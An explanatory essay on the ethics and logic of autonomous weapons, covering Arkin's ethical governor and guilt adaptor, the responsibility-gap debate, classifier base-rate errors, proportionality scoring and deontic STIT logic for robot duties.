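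Guilt = a(β − θ), where β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + τ

new total = old total + Guilt

Here θ is a threshold fixed for each robot at the start of the mission, and τ comes from operator input. The factor a is 1 when the mission's military necessity is low, 0.75 when it is medium and 0.5 when it is high, so the same mistake produces less guilt on a more important mission. Each numbered β measures one kind of harm, and each σ is its weight.

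| Kind of harm | Weight in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what military necessity allows | 25 |

Each class of weapon has its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. When the robot's guilt total passes a threshold, the robot loses that class of weapon for the rest of the mission. The total never falls while the robot is in the field. When it reaches the maximum, the robot loses its last weapon and can only do work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed the mission. Operators can override the adaptor, but Arkin's group wanted those who did to accept responsibility explicitly and submit to an outside review.

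In the demonstration, a simulated unmanned helicopter patrolled two kill zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission had medium necessity and the maximum guilt was 100. The helicopter bombed an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found two dead civilians, and the robot detected a badly damaged building. The adaptor calculated

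0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75.

This passed the threshold for the bombs, so the helicopter attacked its next target with a Hellfire. That strike also killed more civilians than predicted. The total reached 100, and the adaptor disabled every weapon.

Arkin's group chose all these numbers arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism worked, but the structure of the formula still matters because the adaptor responds mainly to bad predictions. Of the 57.75 points, only 1.5 come from the two deaths themselves, while 37.5 come from casualties beyond the permitted level and 18.75 from the building. If the governor had predicted the deaths and its limit had allowed them, they would have added at most 1.5 points. At that rate, the robot could kill 133 civilians in permitted strikes and still have a weapon left. The deaths of the people in the taxi from the governor's convoy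 scenario would likewise add very little to its score.

The term for friendly casualties would also cause trouble if implemented literally. In standard computer arithmetic, zero times infinity gives "not a number", which never tests as greater than a threshold, so the adaptor would then never disable anything. A very large finite weight would avoid the problem.

The adaptor partly offsets the governor's bias toward the most effective weapon by removing the most destructive option after a bad strike. It can only remove weapons, so a poorly chosen weight might make it act too late but could not make the robot fire more. A review after the mission was supposed to turn the robot's mistakes into new prohibitions, but Arkin's group had not built that part.

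### Who answers for the robot?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, doubts that anyone could fairly answer for a fully autonomous weapon. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has made no targeting error, but it may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. His argument has five steps.

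1. A just war requires that someone can fairly be responsible for the deaths in it. Sparrow considers this the least respect that an army owes its enemies, and without it nobody could prosecute war crimes. He accepts that accidents happen, but rejects weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.
2. The programmers are not responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and a machine that learns will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
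3. The commander is not responsible either. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk of a stray shell, but an officer who deploys a machine that truly chooses its own targets does not control its choices.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires the ability to suffer.
5. Nobody else is left, so using the weapon is unethical.

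Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap, a name Andreas Matthias had already used for machines that learn. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but are too young to bear full responsibility. He thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But combat is getting faster and enemies can jam radio links, so armies will be under pressure to remove that person. More than a decade later, in *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) still counted responsibility for a robot's war crimes among the most pressing questions about armed robots.

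Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at every step, though they admit that the advisor will not settle every such issue. They point out that cruise missiles and automatic ship-defence guns already use force with some autonomy, and that people do not generally consider them unethical. Their design avoids part of Sparrow's second step. It keeps opaque machine learning out of the ethical components and allows no learned changes to the constraints during a mission, so anyone with access can read the rules the robot is following.

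Whether a signed record closes the responsibility gap depends on what goes wrong. If two officers override the governor to fire on a hospital, the record identifies them, and they controlled the decision. If a constraint fails to protect ambulances, the record identifies the person who wrote or translated it. But suppose the rules are right and the perception software labels a school bus as a troop carrier, with a certainty above the threshold. The operator has accepted responsibility for the mission, but signing for it gave them no more control over the software. Sparrow objected that it would be unfair to punish an officer for something they could not control, even if the army has assigned them responsibility.

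The operator's signature could still help establish responsibility if the operator knew the risk. Sparrow accepts that an officer answers for artillery fire because everyone knows that shells can go astray. Arkin's group wanted the advisor to explain how the robot identifies targets, but the five steps include no figure for how often it misidentifies them. Telling the operator that the software mislabels, say, one civilian vehicle in 500 would do more to answer Sparrow's objection than asking for another confirmation.

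The philosopher MacIntosh (2017) sees little new in the problem apart from the limits of robot technology at a given time. Commanders already send out soldiers they do not directly control, and clients do the same with lawyers, so people have long applied morality and law to such arrangements. The comparison is also weak because a robot, unlike a soldier, cannot stand trial. That matters less for the school bus, because a soldier who made the same honest mistake might not be guilty of a crime either. Sparrow's objection stands if such errors are typical of the weapon, but if they are rare, they look like the accidents he accepts. The dispute therefore depends partly on error rates, which nobody had measured for Arkin's robot.

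### When the army writes the rules

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Matthias (2011) objects to the idea of a governor itself. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because a runaway engine is useless and dangerous, but an army may want to override its robot's governor when restraint would mean losing a battle. Matthias argues that this clash of interests makes effective control impossible in Arkin's implementation. Sharkey (2017) reports in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that Matthias thinks "ethical advisor" would be a better name for a device that the military can adjust or override.

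Matthias went further in an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* ("We would have to be talking about an alternative universe"). He said that impartial moral rules would sometimes favour the enemy, so an army has no interest in building them faithfully into its weapons. It writes the rules of engagement in private and keeps the program secret. He wanted independent outsiders to design the ethical software and the public to be able to inspect it.

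Much in the design supports his point. The armed forces write the rules of engagement, rate each target's military necessity, set the damage limits and hold both override keys. Only the laws of war come from outside the military, and someone still has to translate them into the robot's logic.

In Arkin's defence, armies also write the rules of engagement for human soldiers, so the conflict of interest is not new. The governor at least makes the rules explicit. Arkin's group also wanted reports of shots forced by an override to go beyond the chain of command, and few soldiers would report themselves in this way. But the army would control the reporting software, so the safeguard works only if somebody independent, perhaps in an official weapons review, checks that the army has left it in place.

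Another of Matthias's objections is weaker. He told Reisener and Lehr that the Kosovo rules of engagement, which Arkin had used as an example, contradict each other. One rule protects civilian objects, while another makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets when they fly over enemy territory, which Matthias took to include airliners. But the governor gives prohibitions priority over obligations, so it would protect an airliner that it recognised as civilian, though recognising one is harder than resolving the conflict between the rules.

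Matthias also argues that the governor leaves out dissent, which he considers central to morality. Soldiers have refused immoral orders, and he fears that obedient robots would have made the Third Reich even worse. Arkin and colleagues agree that an armed robot should refuse unethical orders, and the governor does block orders that break its rules. But Matthias (2020) argues in *Dignity and Dissent in Humans and Non-humans* that a refusal shows moral autonomy only if it is based on the agent's own reasoning and values. A program that makes some choices unavailable does not meet that standard.

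Apart from the question of autonomy, a soldier and the governor differ in practice. A soldier can refuse an order that no written rule forbids, and can keep refusing when two superiors insist. The governor can refuse only what a written rule forbids, and the two-key override exists so that two people can overrule it. Removing the override, as Arkin's group considered, would make those refusals final, but the governor still could not refuse an order that no written rule forbids.

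### From the battlefield to the sickroom

Arkin told Robohub that he wanted the architecture to work beyond any particular set of circumstances. His group calls its version for caregivers and patients with Parkinson's disease an "intervening ethical governor".

The military governor can always obey its prohibitions by doing nothing, but a robot meant to step in when a conversation goes badly can fail by doing nothing. Missing a cue may leave the patient suffering in silence, while reacting to the wrong one interrupts a harmless conversation.

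It is also harder to decide who may override the governor in a patient's home. Military rank determines who holds the keys to an armed robot, but a home has no chain of command. The caregiver whose raised voice makes the robot step in may also be the person most likely to want it switched off. This is a domestic version of the conflict of interests that worried Matthias.

Arkin also continued to study artificial moral emotions outside military work. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a three-year project, with funding from the US National Science Foundation, on how a robot should proceed when different ethical frameworks imply different actions.

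## Whether distinction and proportionality can be written as machine rules

The ethical governor relies on the robot having identified its target correctly, which is a matter of distinction, and on somebody having set an acceptable limit on civilian harm, which is a matter of proportionality. A programmer could easily write both principles as formulas, but it is much harder to build software that can tell whether their conditions are met.

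### What a rule on distinction needs as input

For an attack on a person, a simplified rule fits on one line. The robot may attack person x at time t only if

(C(x) ∨ D(x, t)) ∧ ¬S(x, t) ∧ ¬W(x, t)

C means that x is a combatant, D that x is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities, S that x is surrendering or a prisoner, and W that x is too wounded or sick to fight. The logic is about as simple as the governor's rule on cultural property, but each letter stands for a legal test that someone has to connect to sensor data.

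| Input | Legal test | What a sensor might detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant status | Membership of the armed forces, except as a medic or chaplain | Uniform, rifle, military vehicle | Insurgents often wear ordinary clothes, and some civilians carry rifles |
| Direct participation | A hostile act by a civilian, for as long as it lasts | Someone digging beside a road | Farmers and road crews dig too |
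| Surrender | A clear sign of the intention to surrender | Raised hands, a white flag | A person may not know that an aircraft is watching |
| Wounds | Inability to fight, with no further hostile act | Someone lying still | Snipers also lie still |

Direct participation in hostilities is probably the hardest input. 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets three conditions: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be designed to help one side at the other's expense. A bank robber who shoots at soldiers to get away does not meet the last condition, though on video he may look just like an insurgent. Some logics can represent a person's intention, but other software must first infer it from the video.

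Whether a person may lawfully be attacked also changes with time. A civilian who plants a bomb on Monday and works in his field on Tuesday has normally regained his protection by Tuesday, unless he has a continuing combat role in an armed group. A robot that permanently labels him "hostile" would misapply the law even if it identified him correctly on Monday.

How hard these tests are depends on where the robot works. Sparrow notes in *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) that even anti-personnel mines can lawfully protect a fixed installation if the army marks the area and fences civilians out. A ship's automatic gun that fires only at incoming missiles rarely has to determine whether someone is a lawful target. The tests are hardest when the target is a person in a populated place. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons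 that target people.

### A classifier that is right about half the people it flags

Suppose a drone watches a town of 100 combatants and 1,900 civilians. Its classifier, the software that labels what the camera records, flags 95% of the combatants and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians. That is 95 people from each group, so half of the people it flags are civilians, even though it labels 95% of the town correctly.

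In general, if p is the share of combatants among the people observed, s the share of combatants that the classifier flags and f the share of civilians that it flags, then

P(combatant | flagged) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

With s at 95% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on p, which statisticians call the base rate.

| Combatants among the people observed | Flagged people who are combatants |
|---|---|
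| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |

A test on a range with equal numbers of mock soldiers and mock civilians would produce the first row. If an army then used the same software in a town that matches the third row, five out of six people it flagged would be civilians. In a war nobody knows p exactly, and it may fall overnight if the fighters leave.

To be right about 95% of the people it flags in the original town, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 1 civilian in 380, a nineteenfold reduction in false alarms, while still catching 95% of the combatants. The same calculation applies to human soldiers, and a nervous sentry may wrongly flag more than 5% of civilians. But soldiers can use local knowledge, such as knowing that today is market day, to revise their estimate of who is likely to be in the street.

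### What a certainty threshold can and cannot fix

In Arkin's design, people could respond to such errors by raising the certainty threshold τ. The robot would then mistake fewer civilians for combatants but miss more combatants. This trade-off fits the laws of war, which presume that a person of doubtful status is a civilian.

The threshold works as intended only if the certainty score is the real probability that a person is a combatant. If engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, a score of 0.95 means that a combatant is 19 times as likely as a civilian to produce that evidence (0.95 ÷ 0.05). But civilians outnumber combatants 19 to 1 in the town, so the two ratios cancel out, and someone who scores 0.95 has only an even chance of being a combatant. To make the real probability 95%, the engineers would have to raise τ to about 0.997, which they could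 calculate only if they knew the ratio of civilians to combatants in the town.

A second look helps if it provides new evidence. In this example, a second, independent observation of the same strength would raise the probability from 50% to 95%. But if a surveyor's tripod looks like a mortar from the drone's altitude, it will still look like one ten seconds later, and the second observation adds almost nothing. A different angle or another kind of sensor would be more useful.

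Higher confidence also cannot make up for a missing category. A classifier may assign 99% confidence to "man with a rifle" but have no label for a shepherd guarding his flock or a soldier trying to surrender. Somebody also has to choose the threshold τ, because the law gives no number for how much doubt is too much. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, 100 attacks on people who score exactly 0.95 would hit about five civilians.

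Some distinctions are easier. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* argues that recognising a large medical symbol on a roof is not a difficult problem, and that a drone built on Arkin's model would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which an American gunship attacked in 2015. According to the US military, the crew had taken off without the list of protected sites and mistook the hospital for another building. A governor might well have prevented the attack if it had had the list, or if its sensors could have made out a marking at night. With only the crew's information and no visible marking, it would have had no basis for applying its hospital rule.

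### Estimating harm and judging it excessive

Proportionality requires an attacker to estimate how much harm an attack will do to civilians, and then to judge whether that harm is excessive relative to the military advantage.

The estimate of civilian harm is a prediction that investigators can later compare with what happened. It depends on how many people are in a building, how the walls will fail and where the fragments will go. Software may well become better at making this estimate than a tired officer, although it can't count people no sensor has detected.

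Judging whether civilian harm is excessive is a different kind of problem from estimating that harm. Even a perfect estimate that destroying a radar station will kill three civilians would not determine whether three deaths are excessive, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit.

Arkin's prototype only looks up a limit in its table of military necessity, so people make the judgement beforehand, both when they write the table and when they rate the target. The rating also applies to the target, while the legal test concerns the advantage of a particular attack. Destroying a tank that is about to cross a bridge into a defended town may bring far more advantage than destroying it an hour later, when the bridge is down.

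More recent work tries to calculate how much each ethical consideration should count. Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, consider commanders who use AI to explore more simulated scenarios than people could review. People first design the ethical measures, such as harm to noncombatants or risk to troops. The software then has to combine these measures into a score, and a commander chooses among a few finished plans at the end. The paper assumes that acceptable measures already exist, and it leaves any principle that cannot be measured to the commander.

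The software uses the simulations to calculate how much each measure varies across situations under each plan. It gives more weight to measures that vary more, on the theory that they carry more information. Akay and colleagues accept that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should count for less. This is reasonable for ranking plans, because a measure that doesn't vary can't help distinguish between them. But it would be a bad way to apply the law, since heavy civilian casualties in every scenario may mean that every plan is unlawful.

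The choice of formula matters too. In the simplest one, the software calculates each plan's share pₘ of a measure's total variance, and then

E = −Σ pₘ log₂ pₘ

Each measure's weight is its E divided by the sum of E over all measures. Another formula replaces E with the gap between these shares and the shares a commander expected. The table applies both formulas to two invented measures, with a commander who expected equal variance under both plans.

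| Measure | Variance under plan A | Variance under plan B | Weight from E | Weight from the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian casualties | 0.04 | 0.04 | 68% | 0% |
| Risk to troops | 0.09 | 0.01 | 32% | 100% |

Akay and colleagues write that a measure should not have a high weight if its variance is similar under all plans. In this example, the first formula does the opposite, and the second follows the principle so strictly that it gives civilian casualties no weight. A military lawyer would have no reason to accept either result.

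Lawyers use a human standard instead. In the Galić case, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 had called this person the "reasonable military commander". The committee conceded that commanders with different training and combat experience would not always agree in close cases.

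This standard helps a court review a decision, but it does not give programmers a number to encode. It does suggest a workable division of labour, in which a commander decides how much expected harm is acceptable for a named target during a stated period, and the governor enforces that limit. The commander could then explain the decision to a court. But the limit would have to expire quickly, because the military advantage may disappear while the robot is on its way. The commander's judgement also applies less to what the robot finds the longer it operates out of contact.

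### Does a robot only have to beat the soldiers?

Arkin argues that using a military robot will save civilians if it breaks the laws of war less often than soldiers do in comparable circumstances. He does not claim that a robot could apply distinction and proportionality perfectly.

His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from the Army's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Of the two groups combined, 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third said torture should be allowed in some circumstances, such as to save a comrade's life. Despite ethics training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. Troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically when they were very angry.

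Arkin expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information faster, in addition to lacking anger and being free to hold fire at their own risk. A robot on a mixed team might also report its human colleagues' violations. He adds that robots need not share the human tendency to distort new information to fit a story already in mind. He says this tendency probably played a part when the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

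The survey supports only part of the argument. It defined mistreatment as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking a noncombatant, which a drone has little opportunity to do. It did not measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which is the figure to compare with a classifier's errors. A robot might eliminate abuse that comes from anger and still kill more civilians by mistake than soldiers do.

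The comparison also depends on who would otherwise do the job. A drone pilot in Nevada is in no physical danger, so removing the fear of death would improve a drone's conduct less than an infantry patrol's. Schieman (2022), discussing Arkin's standard in the journal Existenz, agrees that soldiers sometimes break the laws of war, but adds that, with rare exceptions, they do so despite being able to understand them. An army can discipline a soldier who knows the rule and ignores it, but a robot that mistakes a surrender for an ambush needs better perception, which perhaps nobody knows how to build.

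Some people want a higher standard. In Arkin's opinion survey, 56% of respondents rejected the idea of an autonomous robot killing people in war, and their main concern about military robots was the risk to civilian lives.

### Sharkey, Asaro and Human Rights Watch

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued against autonomous targeting in the same 2010 volume of the Journal of Military Ethics as Arkin's article (Lucas 2021 cites the exchange). Sharkey says that robots lack the sensors and situational awareness that distinction requires. He adds that the law defines civilians mostly by what they are not, so it gives programmers no definition they could translate into code. He regards proportionality as a qualitative human judgement for which nobody has a metric.

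Arkin largely concedes the point about current technology. In a 2017 chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), he estimated that ethical autonomy was probably a decade or two away from the battlefield. His answer therefore supports continuing the research, but not deploying a robot before someone has measured its errors.

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that the laws of war and human rights law require a person to consider each decision to kill. On his view, killing without that deliberation is arbitrary even if the machine picks a lawful target, so better measurements would not satisfy him. Arkin replies that a person remains involved at the highest level, because commanders define a robot's mission just as they define a soldier's. This answers Asaro only if approving a mission counts as deliberating about the people the robot later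 finds. It may count for a strike on a known radar station, but that seems doubtful for a week-long search for insurgents.

Human Rights Watch doubts that a robot could understand what people are doing. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* describes a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier may see a worried parent and a game, while a robot may detect one person running towards it and two others with weapons. It also argues that emotions such as compassion restrain soldiers from killing civilians. Human Rights Watch still wants a treaty, and its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that government inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

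Arkin makes a good argument that a robot can wait in situations where a soldier who thinks the guns are real may shoot to save his own life. If the robot is wrong, the army loses a machine. This works only if the army programs its robots to accept such losses, and it helps less when the robot is protecting soldiers nearby. Arkin also argues that a robot without compassion would be free of anger, fear and the desire for revenge. Nobody has good data on whether removing compassion or removing these other emotions has the larger effect.

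Arkin also opposes an outright ban, because he thinks military robots may eventually reduce civilian casualties. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) takes a similarly limited position, defending continued research and development without concluding that armies should use the weapons. Neither side has many measurements, so much depends on who has to prove their case. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that the burden should fall on different sides for different issues, and that advocates of a ban have not yet met theirs. It is fair to ask an army that wants to deploy a particular robot for evidence behind any claim that the robot outperforms soldiers.

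### Can moral judgement be codified?

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted objections that better technology could not remove, and in 2015 they published two. John Danaher, a legal scholar, reconstructs the first in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015):

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning that they can reduce it to a complete list of principles.
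2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore, an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

A further premise is needed to rule the weapons out, namely that only something with moral judgement may decide whom to kill.

Support for the second premise comes from moral philosophy. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully people draw up a moral code, cases will arise in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement depends on general principles at all. Arkin's chapter for UNODA lists practical difficulties that also support the premise. Ethical rules are usually abstract, their conditions are open to interpretation, the actions they require are vague, and they often conflict in particular cases.

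Danaher disputes the first premise, arguing that a programmer does not have to write down every principle because machine learning can infer patterns of judgement from many examples. This may be a good defence of autonomous weapons, but it does little to defend the ethical governor. The main reason for writing the governor's rules as logic was to let a lawyer read and amend them, and a system trained on examples has no formula to read or amend.

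For a rule-based robot, it is better to challenge the unstated premise that the governor must reproduce moral judgement. It doesn't have to if its rules are strict enough to forbid everything the law forbids, and some lawful attacks as well. For example, a rule might ban all fire within 500 metres of any hospital. McDowell's awkward cases would still arise, but in most of them the robot would hold fire when a sensible person would have fired. Arkin calls machine reasoning with this kind of limited scope "bounded morality".

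The strategy can endanger people who need the robot's protection. A robot guarding a refugee camp, for example, may let attackers through because they are too close to a clinic. The strategy also suits distinction better than proportionality, because the only limit on civilian harm that is safely below "excessive" in every case is zero, which is much stricter than the law. An army might accept a limit of zero for some missions, such as attacks on ships far from shore, but probably not for fighting in a city.

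Another reply is to accept the whole argument but question how much it matters. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who selects the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine with no moral judgement that selects the wrong target 5% of the time. If these invented figures were real, the people living near the target would have a strong reason to prefer the machine.

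### Killing for the right reasons

The second objection applies even to a machine that makes fewer mistakes. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There is a serious moral reason not to give decisions about killing in war to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
4. Therefore, there is a serious moral reason not to let them decide whom to kill, however accurate they are.

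Purves, Jenkins and Strawser support the first premise by imagining a soldier who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He kills only lawful targets and never causes excessive harm. Most people would still find something wrong with sending him, so following the rules does not seem to be all that matters. A sociopath who obeys the same rules and feels nothing is a closer match for a robot. The three philosophers accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection.

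An obvious weakness of this objection is that a machine that cannot act for reasons cannot act for bad ones either. Purves and Jenkins, two of the three philosophers, later acknowledged this in a paper with Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. It says the objection "cuts both ways", and that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the robots. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reasons is morally preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right ones but may not. He thinks only ideal soldiers would be better. The troops in the Iraq survey who wanted to treat every noncombatant as an insurgent fall far short of that ideal.

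Young's reply is strong against the example of the hateful soldier but weaker against that of the sociopath. Replacing ordinary troops with obedient sociopaths would also eliminate some bad motives, but many people would still object to it.

A more direct reply is that the reasons belong to the people who send the weapon. Nobody expects a cruise missile to act for the right reasons, because its commander chose the target. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow recognises a similar problem for the claim that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. He says that the strongest form of this claim requires the robot itself to do the killing, and that the claim is weaker if the robot is only a means by which its commanders kill. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) also concludes that the argument of Purves and his co-authors is unsound.

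The missile comparison works better the more the commander has decided. A robot that may attack only one identified radar station is close to a missile, but one that searches a district and chooses among the people it finds is not, because its commander had no reason to kill any of them in particular. A governor's written rules help a little by recording why its designers ruled out some targets, but they don't give anyone's reason for choosing among the rest.

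Skerker and colleagues eventually moved to another argument, which models soldiers as parties to an agreement. Each soldier gives up the right not to be attacked, but only in relation to opponents who can understand the value of a human life. An army that sends a robot breaks this agreement, because its soldiers cannot transfer their permission to kill to a machine. On this view, a robot could follow distinction and proportionality perfectly and still wrong the enemy soldiers it killed. The argument fits volunteers best, because conscripts made no such agreement. Skerker and colleagues set aside the more complex argument for including conscripts.

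## Two hospital robots and the logic of what an agent ought to do

A robot with perfect information about its targets would still face questions that a list of forbidden conditions cannot answer. It might need to know what to do after breaking a rule, or which duties belong to it and which to the robot beside it. Arkin told Robohub that his group was not the first to explore deontic logic for such purposes, and named Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that a robot should act only when it can prove, in a deontic logic chosen by people, that the action is permissible. Their work received some funding from a US Air Force laboratory. Their example is a pair of robots in an intensive-care unit.

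### Do not fire, but if you fire, limit the harm

Standard deontic logic adds two axioms and a rule to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If p ought to lead to q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case.
- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- If p is provable, then so is Op.

These look harmless, but they cause trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, the rules for what to do after a breach. Let f stand for "the robot fires" and m for "the robot fires its smallest missile". The robot's instructions, and what it then does, are:

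1. O¬f (do not fire)
2. f → Om (if you fire, limit the harm by using the smallest missile)
3. f (the robot fires)

Lines 2 and 3 give Om. The robot cannot fire its smallest missile without firing, so m → f is true by definition, and the rule turns it into O(m → f). The first axiom then lets us derive Of from Om, and the second lets us derive ¬O¬f from Of, which contradicts line 1. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot that acts on whatever it can prove permissible could prove that bombing a hospital is permissible.

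A programmer might try to avoid this by writing the second instruction as O(f → m). That removes the contradiction, but the instruction then adds nothing, because O¬f already implies it. O¬f equally implies "if you fire, use the largest bomb".

*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) compares three ways of writing a related puzzle, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. The paper's example is about theft and punishment, but the table below uses a robot that should call an ambulance (a) if it fires and leave the ambulance free if it does not.

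| Instruction or fact | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | O¬f | O¬f | O¬f |
| If you fire, call an ambulance | f → Oa | O(f → a) | f → Oa |
| If you do not fire, do not call one | O(¬f → ¬a) | O(¬f → ¬a) | ¬f → O¬a |
| The robot fires | f | f | f |
| What follows | A contradiction | The robot ought not to call an ambulance | The robot ought to call an ambulance |

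Furbach and colleagues used a theorem prover called Hyper to show that the first version is inconsistent. They fault the second because its ambulance rule adds nothing to the ban on firing. A worse problem in practice is that it gives a robot that has just shot someone a duty not to call for help. They prefer the third version, which gives the right answer here. The rule about the smallest missile has the same form but still produced a contradiction, because firing a small missile necessarily involves firing, while calling an ambulance does not.

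All three versions are reasonable translations of the same English sentences, so a lawyer who approved the English would have no reason to expect different results. Thomason and a co-author at the University of Michigan write that logicians have worked on Chisholm's puzzle constantly since 1963 without finding a definitive solution. They argue that it has no single solution because it combines several separate problems.

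### Moments, histories and choices

To include agents and their choices, Bringsjord's group used an action logic called STIT, short for "seeing to it that". It treats time as a tree that branches towards the future. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is one complete path through it. At each moment an agent has several choices, and each choice is a set of the histories that pass through that moment. By choosing, the agent rules out the histories in the other sets. Which of the remaining histories happens depends on chance and other agents.

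An agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history in the set it chooses. *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, gives an example of a moment with four histories. The agent's first choice contains histories 1 and 2, and its second contains 3 and 4. The statement q is true on histories 1 and 2, and p is true only on history 1. An agent that makes the first choice sees to it that q, but not that p, because p is false on history 2. In the same way, a drone that fires sees to it that a missile leaves the rail, but not that the missile hits, because on some histories it misses.

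The tree helps with some contrary-to-duty rules. *Session 10* (2019), a Ruhr University Bochum course page on this logic, gives the example of Anne, who ought to fly to her aunt and, if she doesn't, ought to phone. At first, the best history is the one in which she flies. Once she has missed the flight, that history is no longer possible, and the best one left is the one in which she phones. A robot that has already fired can work out in the same way that it should call an ambulance. The method works only when the breach comes first, so it does not help with the smallest missile, where the robot breaks one rule and obeys the other with the same shot.

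### Why "it ought to be that she gambles" is bad advice

An earlier formula, OEq, represents an agent's duty as a state of affairs. It means that it ought to be the case that the robot brings about q. Horty (2001) argues in *Agency and deontic logic* that this is a mistake. His best-known counterexample concerns a gambler. In the Bochum version, losing the bet has a value of −20 and refusing to bet has a value of 5. Suppose that winning has a value of 10.

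| Choice | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 or −20 |
| Refrain | 5 |

If whatever happens on the best history ought to be the case, then it ought to be that the agent wins. That history includes her gambling, so it also ought to be that she sees to it that she gambles. Few people would advise her to gamble, because she cannot control whether she wins.

Horty therefore compares whole choices. One choice is at least as good as another if its worst result is no worse than the other's best. When there are several agents, he makes this comparison separately for each combination of the other agents' choices. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) describes this as treating their joint behaviour as a state of nature. One choice dominates another if it is at least as good in every such state, but the other is not at least as good as it in every state. Agent i ought to see to it that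 p, written here as Oᵢp, if every undominated choice guarantees p.

Suppose a student is deciding whether to study, and the university is choosing between a strict examiner and a lenient one. If studying leads to a better result with either examiner, the student ought to study. For a gambler, gambling may turn out better or worse than refraining, so neither choice dominates and she has no duty either way.

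This is better than a duty to gamble, but still too permissive for a weapon. The logic contains no probabilities. Gambling would remain undominated, and therefore permissible, even if the losing outcome were worth −20 million. The same logic would permit a shot that will probably gain a little but may kill a hundred people.

### Murakami's axioms for several agents

A robot cannot easily draw the whole tree of possible futures, so it needs axioms from which a program can derive duties directly. Yuko Murakami, a Japanese logician, supplied them for Horty's logic in 2004 and summarised the system in a later talk, Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*. It covers any fixed number of agents at a single moment. Write □p for "p is settled, whatever anyone chooses", ◇p for "p is possible", and Eᵢp for "agent i sees to it that p". Two principles that hold in the logic matter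 most for robots:

Oᵢp → ◇Eᵢp (an agent can do what it ought to do)

(◇E₁p ∧ ◇E₂q) → ◇(E₁p ∧ E₂q) (agents choose independently)

Under the second, if one agent can bring about p and another can bring about q, they can do both at once, so no agent can take away another's options at the moment of choice.

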